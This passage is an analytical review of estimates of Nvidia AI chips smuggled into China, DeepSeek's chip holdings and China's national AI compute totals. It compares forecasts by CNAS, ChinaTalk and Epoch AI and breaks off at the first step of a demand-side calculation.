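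They considered two routes. In one, many shell companies place small orders with distributors, which they thought would bring in about 1,500 chips in 2025. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies in third countries, buy in bulk from Nvidia or server makers, and send a large share of the chips on to China. They estimated 14,000 chips for that route. Their overall figure was lower, partly because they suspected that smuggling was harder than it looked from afar.

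The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a forecast in the same month, with Grunewald again as an author. It gave a 50 per cent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025).

Both forecasts now look far too low. Epoch AI's median estimates are 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025, which gives the CNAS forecast a score of 0.07 and the IAPS forecast a score of 0.02. Even if Epoch AI's figures were three times too high, the CNAS forecast would still be too low by a factor of about 4 and the IAPS forecast by a factor of about 17.

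Grunewald and Aird underestimated the share of chips that smugglers could divert, not the size of the market. They wrote that 200,000 chips would be about 4 per cent of the restricted chips produced in 2025, which implies that they expected production of roughly 5 million. That was reasonable, given that Nvidia had sold 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Their estimate also dates from 4 October 2023, shortly before the restrictions on the A800 and H800 made smuggling much more attractive.

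The forecasts were right that smuggling would grow, and Grunewald and Aird were right to expect more smuggling through bulk buyers than through small shell companies. The two largest cases alleged since then both involve companies that bought billions of dollars' worth of servers.

### CNAS's estimate for 2024

By June 2025 Grunewald and Fist had much more evidence, and their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including one order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. A Chinese start-up founder had guessed that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China.

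The authors also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers on one of the sites gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 processors per server listing and 400 per card listing:

(57 × 1,200) + (75 × 400) = 98,400

Their figure of around 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024 comes from this evidence, which is weak. Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings were probably fake and that the largest deals would not appear online. Several sellers could also have been advertising the same chips.

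The median of 140,000 came from a simulation of the two routes from the 2023 work. For each route, the authors multiplied quantities such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each sold in a year, drawing every input at random from a range. They then weighted the routes by how likely they thought each was.

They sometimes sounded more certain than their model justified. They wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, but their 90% interval started at 17,500. Elsewhere they called a total above 100,000 "more likely than not", which fits their median of 140,000 much better.

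### ChinaTalk and the Supermicro indictment

ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e, published in April 2026, adds CNAS's 140,000 chips for 2024 to a new estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's chips as one H100e, reasoning that smugglers would concentrate on the best chips. But CNAS's model included many A100s, and Epoch AI converts CNAS's median estimate to only 103,000 H100e.

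ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e for the total. Those are simply the ends of the two yearly ranges added together:

17,500 + 176,000 = 193,500

780,000 + 565,000 = 1,345,000

This is correct only if an estimate that is too low for one year is always equally too low for the other. Otherwise the combined range should be narrower. Adding the medians causes a smaller error, which makes the total too low, because both distributions have long upper tails. When Epoch AI combined the same two estimates as chip counts, it got a median of 378,000, but the separate medians add up to 352,000.

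The top of the 2025 range is also surprisingly low. ChinaTalk thought smuggling had grown since 2024, yet its upper estimate for 2025 is 565,000 H100e, below the upper estimate of 780,000 it took from CNAS for 2024.

The largest case became public just before ChinaTalk finished its count. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes false documents and dummy servers set up to mislead inspectors. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro has said the defendants' actions broke its policies.

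Prosecutors allege that a pass-through firm, which they call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. They also allege that most of its orders went to China, which would put the total sent there above $1.25 billion. The Justice Department gives a specific figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it says at least $510 million of servers went to China.

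Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips and assumes that half were B200s, which gives 141,000 H100e. At the same rate, the $510 million comes to about 29,000 H100e. The difference of about 112,000 H100e is larger than the combined total of all but one of the other alleged cases.

This case led ChinaTalk to raise the lower bound in its simulation, which moved its median for 2025 up from 240,000 H100e. A model that already allowed for large undiscovered schemes should have moved less when one was discovered. By Epoch AI's conversion, the case amounted to 59 per cent of ChinaTalk's earlier median for the whole year, although some of the purchases dated from 2024.

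### Megaspeed, and the risk of counting chips twice

The other very large case is Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia servers to Alibaba. According to a Bloomberg report that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. It assumes that 80 per cent of them were B200s, which puts their total computing power at about 111,000 H100e.

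Missing chips are much weaker evidence of smuggling than an indictment. Some could have been in transit, in storage or with a legitimate buyer elsewhere. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips.

A few days later, prosecutors in the Supermicro case alleged that a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, had worked with Liaw and another defendant to divert servers for Megaspeed and its customers, among others (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Oreskovic notes that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

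The link makes Megaspeed's involvement more credible, but it also means Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. In April, Epoch AI added the two cases together because Company-1 and Megaspeed appeared to be different companies with different suppliers. Adding them may still be right. If the Supermicro servers went to China under other buyers' names, they would not appear in Megaspeed's import records, and the two figures would not overlap. But if all 50,000 missing chips were in Company-1's servers, the total for all alleged cases would fall from 282,000 H100e to 171,000.

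The new charges could also raise the total. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), prosecutors allege that Liaw asked a broker to use a Japanese company to order more than 1,000 servers whose real buyer was Megaspeed. At eight chips per server, that would be more than 8,000 chips, which may not be included in Company-1's $2.5 billion. The broker pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, so at least part of the case no longer rests on allegations alone.

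Other cases have emerged since Epoch AI made its list. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. At the conversion rate Epoch AI used for Supermicro, $300 million of servers would be about 17,000 H100e. Any of these servers shipped before 2026 belong in the same total.

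### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI's list has 12 cases of alleged diversion, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up 89 per cent of the H100e. The other ten range from a case involving a student with six chips to one involving about 10,000 H100s.

Epoch AI first discounts these figures. It assumes that between half and all of Company-1's $2.5 billion of servers reached China, and up to 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. It then takes off about 20 per cent from the whole list for inaccurate reports. Using the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation:

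1. Supermicro comes to about 106,000 H100e, three quarters of the full allegation.
2. Megaspeed comes to about 55,000.
3. The other ten cases add about 30,000, for a total of 191,000.
4. Taking off 20 per cent leaves about 150,000.

Next, Epoch AI divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks journalists and investigators have detected. Its median for that share is about 25 per cent, so the 150,000 H100e become 600,000. Other detection rates give very different totals:

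| Share detected | Total if the known cases are discounted to 150,000 H100e | Total if all 282,000 H100e are taken at face value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 600,000 | 1.1 million |
| 60% | 250,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 350,000 |

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mostly because the detection rate is uncertain.

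Epoch AI gives the range for the rate as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The note's range probably matches the model, because Epoch AI's median is 24.5 per cent. Elsewhere in the model, Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. If it also used one for the rate, the median would be the square root of the product of the range's two ends, which is 24.5 per cent for a range of 10 to 60 per cent and about 28 per cent for 10 to 80 per cent.

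More seriously, nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI drew on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that smugglers' past sales are easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. But the total depends on the share of chips detected, not the share of smugglers. If the 150,000 H100e detected are a quarter of the total, another 450,000 remain undetected, which would take three more schemes as large as the one alleged at Supermicro or a great many small ones. Large schemes leave more records and involve more people, so investigators may already have found a bigger share of the chips than of the smugglers.

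There are also reasons to think the rate is low. Epoch AI notes that a long time passed between the US government's hold on shipments to Company-1 and the indictment, so other investigations may still be secret. Public records alone reveal little. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips from 2023 to 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, or about 0.5 per cent of the value of Company-1's purchases. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly passed US inspections with replica servers after the real ones had left.

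### Counting the sellers in China

The other half of Epoch AI's model is based on sales within China, where selling restricted chips is legal and sellers have to be visible enough to attract customers. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an estimate for buyers who arrange their own imports.

For 2024 Epoch AI uses CNAS's range of 38 to 150 sellers, which fits the press reports. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. The range for one seller's yearly volume is 204 to 12,000 chips, also mostly from CNAS. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips:

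75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips

117,000 ÷ 0.82 = 143,000 chips

However, a few big dealers raise the average well above the midpoint. If sellers' volumes follow a lognormal distribution over that range, the average is about 2,700 chips, which would raise the total to nearly 250,000. The press reports are not enough to determine which total is closer to the truth. Many sellers told reporters that they had dozens of chips a month, while one described a single order for 2,000.

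For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because fewer reports gave a number. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the H20 was unavailable. The Financial Times had reported that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in those months, nearly $400 million through one company, Gate of the Era.

This half of the model gives a higher median, 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The estimate could be too high if dealers trade with each other, since a chip that passes through two dealers would count twice, or too low if the largest buyers avoid dealers more often than Epoch AI assumes.

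Epoch AI averages random draws from the two halves to get its final figure, giving more weight to the diversion half. The median is 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The bottom of the interval is higher than for either half alone, because unusually low draws from both halves rarely coincide. That is reasonable if the two halves are independent, but they share evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and some of the chips in the Financial Times report may have come from the scheme alleged at Supermicro.

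Epoch AI calls it almost certain that more than 300,000 H100e were smuggled, but the half of its analysis that estimates diversion is less conclusive. If that half's estimate follows a lognormal distribution, there is roughly a one in six chance that the true total is below even the 282,000 H100e in the list of allegations. The total could be that low if, for example, few of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and investigators had already found most of the smuggling.

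### How much the estimates agree

| Year and unit | Earlier median | Epoch AI's median | Epoch AI ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 1.24 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 1.30 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 | 1.54 |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 | 1.54 |

All the figures in the table come from Epoch AI's comparison, which gives CNAS's median as 136,000 rather than the rounded 140,000. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power are about 1.5 times the earlier ones in both years. Roughly half of the difference arises because Epoch AI assumes a newer mix of chips. For 2024 it assumes that 83 per cent were H100s or H200s, compared with 67 per cent in CNAS's model. For 2025 it assumes that about half were Blackwells, and its average chip is worth 1.7 H100e, compared with 1.4 in ChinaTalk's estimate. The rest arises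 because Epoch AI estimates a higher number of chips.

For both 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI's median and the earlier median fall inside each other's intervals. This means very little for 2024, because CNAS's interval is so wide, from 13,000 to 599,000 H100e. The 2025 comparison is a slightly stricter test because ChinaTalk's range is narrower, from 176,000 to 565,000. Epoch AI's median of 480,000 falls nearer the top of that range.

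The estimates would probably have agreed even if all of them were wrong, because they share sources. ChinaTalk used CNAS's median for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its range for sellers in 2024, and most of its range for their sales, from CNAS. Epoch AI's most original contribution is the half of its estimate that covers diversion, but half of the evidence for that part, measured by computing power, comes from the Supermicro case, which ChinaTalk had also used.

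If the known cases amount to 150,000 H100e, ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 implies that investigators and reporters have found 33 per cent of smuggled computing power, while Epoch AI's 660,000 implies 23 per cent. No available evidence shows which rate is more accurate, so the rates give no good reason to prefer either total. Epoch AI's assumption about newer chips is better supported, however, because prosecutors, the Financial Times and the reports on Megaspeed all describe substantial numbers of Blackwells.

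### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Trade statistics can be used to check estimates of smuggling without guessing how much of it is detected. A September 2026 study, summarised on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap of about $3.2 billion consistent with smuggling.

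Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because the exporter has to hide the destination from Malaysian officials, while the importer has less to fear from Chinese customs. The $3.2 billion gap would represent about 100,000 chips at the roughly $31,000 per chip that Epoch AI's Supermicro figures imply. If half of them were B200s, the total would be about 180,000 H100e. But importers may have declared the prices they paid to smugglers, which Epoch AI says can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The gap would then represent only 50,000 to 70,000 chips.

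The gap could also have innocent explanations. Import statistics usually record where goods were made, while export statistics record where they were headed when they left. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could therefore appear as a Malaysian product in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Some of those servers could have contained legally sold H20s, and less than a fifth of the $17.5 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold to China would fill the gap. Servers without AI chips could also account for some of it. Freight and insurance, which import values often include and export values often leave out, are too small to explain a sixfold difference.

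The gap could also understate smuggling. Chips labelled as tea or toys, a method sellers described to reporters, would not appear as servers in either country's figures. Chips that travelled through other countries would not appear in a comparison with Malaysia. Even if the whole gap is smuggling, it equals only about a fifth of what Epoch AI's 466,000 chips would have cost. The gap therefore supports the claim that smuggling was large, but it is equally consistent with ChinaTalk's total.

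Malaysia had enough chips to divert. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese data showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The surge came just before and during the weeks when prosecutors say $510 million of Supermicro's servers went to China. But Tom's Hardware also links the surge to buyers rushing to get hardware before a planned US rule on AI chip exports took effect. Many of the chips went into Malaysian data centres, where Chinese companies could rent them legally.

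## DeepSeek's chip holdings

The best-known estimate of a single Chinese company's chip holdings is that the AI lab DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips in January 2025. DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1, and people wanted to know how a small lab under export controls had built it. The estimate originally counted "Hopper" chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. As people repeated it, it became 50,000 H100s, which would have about twice as much computing power. This also made the claim a more serious accusation, because US rules banned sales of the H100 to China.

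### From Hoppers to H100s

In November 2024, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote on X that DeepSeek had over 50,000 Hoppers. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, brought the number to a much larger audience on 23 January 2025, in a CNBC interview at Davos that Newsio (2025) reposted. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," Wang said, according to Fortune (2025), adding that the lab couldn't talk about them because of the export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. Wang gave no source. Scale AI sold training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta, so he had good contacts in American AI, but he had no obvious way of knowing which chips a Chinese lab held.

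SemiAnalysis published its own breakdown eight days later. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, wrote that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hoppers, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". They put the H800s at about 10,000 and the H100s at about 10,000. For the H20 they gave no number, only that DeepSeek had orders for many more, so the usual figure of 30,000 is what remains after subtraction. The mix converts to H100e as follows:

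10,000 H800s × 1.00 = 10,000

10,000 H100s × 1.00 = 10,000

30,000 H20s × 0.15 = 4,500

Total = 24,500 H100e

Wang's figure is therefore 2.04 times SemiAnalysis's in arithmetic capacity, which matters most for training. But SemiAnalysis's mix of chips has the memory bandwidth of about 56,000 H100s, so Wang's figure was slightly low for running finished models.

The change of name mattered more for how many of the chips were likely smuggled. Nvidia had sold both the H800 and the H20 to China legally, so only the 10,000 H100s in SemiAnalysis's mix were likely smuggled. In Wang's version, all 50,000 chips would likely have been smuggled, which would be more than a third of CNAS's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China in 2024.

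Press reports changed other details. Cyber Daily's *DeepSeek allegedly used banned chips, says Scale AI CEO* (2025) reported Wang as claiming that DeepSeek "made use of" 50,000 H100s, in a story about how it trained its latest model, although Wang had said only that DeepSeek had them. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* kept the word "Hopper" but replaced "access to" with "fleet", although Patel and colleagues had written that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, which also used them for trading.

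### What the estimate rested on

Patel and colleagues didn't show how they counted the chips, and referred readers to SemiAnalysis's paid model. They also published two sums of money, but these add little support for the count. One is $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers, which is probably the chip count converted into dollars. At $30,000 for each H100 or H800 and $12,000 for each H20, the 50,000 Hoppers would cost $960 million as bare chips, or about $1.3 billion in servers if the 38 per cent premium on H100 servers applies to all of them. High-Flyer's older cluster of about 10,000 A100s cost 1 billion yuan, or about $140 million, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). Together, the Hopper servers and the A100 cluster come to almost $1.5 billion.

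Patel and colleagues were "confident" that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs. The A100 cluster and 10,000 H800s would account for about $440 million of that, and the remaining $60 million would buy 5,000 H20s. DeepSeek could therefore have spent $500 million on the A100s and only 15,000 Hoppers, none of them smuggled. Patel and colleagues didn't publish evidence for the other 35,000 Hoppers in their estimate.

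### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek has published figures for particular jobs but never its total chip holdings. Its December 2024 paper on V3, the model underlying R1, reported 2.78 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek’s Nvidia GPUs* (2025). That is about 57 days of continuous use. The widely cited training cost of $5.576 million comes from pricing those GPU-hours at $2 each.

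Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek published the figures for R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on a preliminary version, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours on R1 itself. Including data preparation, this came to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same hourly price. They also disclosed using A100s for earlier experiments on a smaller model.

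A training run is a poor measure of a company's chip holdings. An estimate of DeepSeek's stock based on R1 would have been 512 chips, a quarter of the number it used for V3. A lab chooses the size of a cluster to suit the job, and its other chips may be running experiments or serving customers. Gregory Allen of CSIS made this point to Congress in *Written Testimony*, noting that the V3 cost left out hundreds of earlier experiments and the computing needed to run the model for users.

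*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham 2026) estimates that the final run may take one fifth or less of the computing used to develop a frontier model, with the omitted work taking the rest. If V3's final run took exactly a fifth, the whole project used about 14 million GPU-hours, which 1,600 H800s could supply in a year. DeepSeek could still have held 50,000 chips, but V3 is not evidence that it needed that many.

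Serving R1 took a similar number of chips. DeepSeek calculated in February 2025 that the model's daily revenue was $562,027 at a profit margin of 545 per cent, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Daily costs were therefore about $87,000, which at $2 per chip per hour pays for about 1,800 chips running continuously. DeepSeek said these were H800s. This is mild evidence that DeepSeek did not have a large stock of H20s, which are well suited to this work, though H20s on order in January might not have arrived by February.

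Adding High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s to the 2,048 H800s used for V3 gives a minimum of about 5,200 H100e for the two companies. DeepSeek has since become less open about its hardware. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) cite reports that DeepSeek trained its newer V4 model on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but they found no mention of Huawei hardware in the company's technical documents.

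### Claims about restricted chips

Nvidia responded to the uproar in January 2025 by calling DeepSeek's work "fully" compliant with export rules (Saleem, *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*). In June a senior US official contradicted this, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s. Nvidia replied that its own review had found lawfully acquired H800s. In December The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwells, which Nvidia called far-fetched.

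Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny smuggling, and the unnamed official offered no public evidence. Both sides could be partly right, because DeepSeek could have trained V3 and R1 on legal H800s while holding H100s for other work. None of these statements included a total, so they can't be used to check the 50,000 figure.

### The leaked investor meeting

The first total attributed to DeepSeek itself came from a leak. DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, of about $7 billion, in May or June 2026, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors online. A Chinese transcript of his remarks spread in July. In the copy hosted by the finance site Gelonghui, Liang puts DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He calls the previous year's total fairly small and expects more large batches within months,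 nearly all from Nvidia.

"H-equivalent" is ambiguous. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* translated it as "H-series GPUs", while Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* gave it as H100s, the same substitution as in 2025. This time the substitution probably doesn't affect the estimate, because the H100, H800 and H200 have the same peak arithmetic performance. Only the H20 would change the result, and that reading is unlikely because 20,000 H20s equal just 3,000 H100e, less than the minimum implied by High-Flyer's A100s and the V3 cluster.

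Liang also says that Huawei had set aside capacity for about 16,000 cards, compared with well over 100,000 for the big internet companies. The 16,000 were probably not part of the 20,000. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek said in April that V4's capacity would stay limited until Huawei's new Ascend 950PR systems shipped at scale in the second half of the year. At Cunningham's ratio of 4.5 to 5.1 Ascend 950s per Nvidia Blackwell, the 16,000 would add 8,000 to 9,000 H100e.

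The timing of the Nvidia deliveries makes it unclear where DeepSeek's chips came from. Licensed H200s didn't reach Chinese buyers until August 2026, after the transcript had spread, and reaching 10,000 H100e with H20s would take about 67,000 of them. More likely, DeepSeek bought restricted chips from dealers or installed some of its hardware abroad. In a remark quoted by ChinaTalk, Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its rivals did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

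#### Is it genuine?

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the document when Zhang reported on it, and the Gelonghui copy carries a warning that it is unconfirmed. But there is good evidence that the meeting took place and that much of the transcript is real. ChainCatcher published matching remarks, apparently by June, before the full text spread. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people who knew what Liang told investors about Huawei, and their account overlaps with the transcript. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes a recording lasting 3 hours and 44 minutes.

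Liang's reaction also suggests that the leak was real. According to a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2026), he suspended a further funding round partly because he was frustrated by online reports of his comments. However, Bloomberg had not verified the posts, and he might have been just as frustrated by invented remarks.

The evidence for the chip count is weaker than the evidence for the meeting. Yicai, the outlet Zhang writes for, saw minutes that also give the figure as 20,000, but these may come from the same recording. The Gelonghui text has garbled passages typical of automatic transcription, which can get numbers wrong. However, Liang gives the figure twice in quick succession, so a single misheard word wouldn't explain it. The host later asks investors not to pass on sensitive details, including the number of cards.

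### How the 50,000 compares

If most of the 20,000 had just arrived, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100e in early 2026, and no more than that a year earlier unless it had since sold or retired many chips.

| Figure | Date it refers to | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed A100s and H800s, with High-Flyer | 2024 | about 5,200 |
| SemiAnalysis's mix | January 2025 | about 24,500 |
| Wang's 50,000 H100s | January 2025 | 50,000 |
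| Liang, before the latest deliveries | Early 2026 | under 10,000 |
| Liang, total | Mid-2026 | about 20,000 |

On this evidence, SemiAnalysis overestimated DeepSeek's computing power by a factor of at least 2.4, and Wang by a factor of at least 5. Undelivered H20s can't account for SemiAnalysis's error, because H20s make up only 4,500 of the 24,500 H100e in its estimate. The remaining 20,000 H100s and H800s would still be more than twice the maximum implied by Liang's remarks.

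A better explanation is that Liang may have counted only DeepSeek's chips, while SemiAnalysis counted chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer. But High-Flyer would then have needed at least 14,500 H100e of its own, more than DeepSeek had. Liang may also have understated the total. A small number made DeepSeek's results look more impressive and its need for money more obvious, although misleading investors who had just put in billions would have been risky.

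The number of chips is harder to test than their computing power. DeepSeek could have had 50,000 Hoppers and still been below 10,000 H100e if fewer than 3,000 were H100s or H800s and the rest were H20s. SemiAnalysis's total would then be right but its breakdown badly wrong, and Liang's total could not also include High-Flyer's A100s. The count is therefore doubtful but not disproved. A stock market prospectus might settle it, but Liang postponed DeepSeek's listing after the leak, according to ChinaTalk.

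## Totals for the whole country

To estimate a national total, researchers have to combine chips from every source and decide whether to include those that Chinese companies rent abroad. They have tried four methods: counting known clusters, counting chips, adding up sources of supply, and working back from demand. China's government also publishes a national figure, which is close to the best outside estimate of the chips inside the country.

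### Counting clusters

Epoch AI's 2025 study *Trends in AI Supercomputers* collected data on large AI clusters around the world. The US had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset and China had 15 per cent, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). But the dataset covered only about 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and others have repeated its percentages as if they were shares of the world total. For instance, Tao (2025) cites Epoch AI in *China's AI compute centers* for the claim that China holds roughly 15 per cent of global AI compute.

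A sample like this gives the right share only if researchers find Chinese clusters as easily as clusters elsewhere. China's true share would be 26 per cent if they were half as likely to find a Chinese cluster, and 8 per cent if they were twice as likely. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese data as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little. But the dataset also missed most of the computing power outside China, so an undercount of Chinese clusters doesn't mean that 15 per cent is too low.

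China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each at the end of June 2026, according to a Chinese government count reported in TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Together they must have held at least 520,000 accelerators. This is a minimum for the national total, and it is far below any estimate of that total.

### Counting chips

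CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, used SemiAnalysis data to project that China would have 4.6 million accelerators at the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the US. (One heading gives China's total as 4.8 million, but its parts add up to 4.59 million.) Later estimates suggest that each part was too high.

| Chips | CSIS's projection | Later estimate | CSIS ÷ later |
|---|---|---|---|
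| A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 237,500 (Epoch AI) | 3.3 |
| H20 and B20 | 1.9 million | 1.5 million (Epoch AI, H20 only) | 1.3 |
| Ascend 910B and 910C, 2024–2025 | 1.9 million | 1.31 million (SemiAnalysis) | 1.45 |
| Total | 4.59 million | 3.04 million | 1.5 |

The H20 projection assumed deliveries that the April 2025 licence requirement then stopped. That requirement does not explain the errors in the A800 and H800 figures, because Nvidia had stopped selling both chips to China in 2023.

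The total was still about right because Harithas left out other chips, including around 200,000 A100s and, by ChinaTalk's count, about 1.2 million accelerators sold by the smaller Chinese designers. Adding those and a few AMD chips brings the later estimates to about 4.5 million. Harithas deliberately excluded smuggled chips, and including Epoch AI's median estimate for them would bring the total to nearly 5 million.

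A count of chips puts the American lead at three to one, but Harithas acknowledges that the gap in computing power is larger because American chips are better. Epoch AI calculates that the five biggest American cloud companies held about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. ChinaTalk's estimate for the chips inside China is 1.8 million H100e, which makes the American lead in computing power nearly eight to one.

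### Adding up the sources

ChinaTalk's April 2026 count is the most complete published sum. It has four parts.

| Source | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| **Inside China** | **1,816,000** | |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
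| **Total** | **2,842,000** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The headline figure of 2.8 million covers everything Chinese companies can use, inside or outside China. The relevant figure for what has been allowed into the country under export controls is 1.8 million.

The interval for the total is too wide if the four estimates are otherwise sound, because its ends are the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. ChinaTalk's smuggling range has the same flaw. If the errors in the four estimates were independent, the interval would be about 2.2 to 4.0 million. The correct width is probably between the two, since a few errors would affect several estimates at once.

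#### Computing rented abroad

ChinaTalk's figure for rented computing comes from a simulation by Aqib Zakaria. Zakaria assigned a range to each known cluster that Chinese companies use abroad, added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered access. The largest uncertainty concerns a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. The number of chips is known for a few sites, such as those used by the Chinese company INF Tech.

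No later count exists to check this figure, but individual deals give a sense of scale. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent agreed to rent in Japan come to about 37,500 H100e, so the median equals about 27 such deals. If the 86,000 processors that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites had the same mix that Epoch AI assumes for the missing ones, they would equal about 190,000 H100e, almost a fifth of the median. A million H100e is therefore plausible, but the known deals don't show whether the total is closer to 600,000 or 1.8 million.

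Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies could use much of this computing for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. A commenter objected that the delay shouldn't matter much and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were a more likely obstacle. The commenter seems to be right about the delay, because the constant exchange of data during training is between chips in the same cluster, and the engineers can be on another continent.

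### Working back from demand

ChinaTalk's companion piece, by Nick Corvino, reaches 2.8 million H100e from estimates of what Chinese companies do with their chips. Its individual components are surprisingly small. Business customers who reach models through an API account for about 50,000 H100e running continuously, recommendation systems on apps such as Douyin for 30,000, and surveillance, military and industrial uses for 45,000. Some 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000 between them. The calculation gets from these to 2.8 million as follows:

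1. All inference needs 237,000 H100e working continuously.
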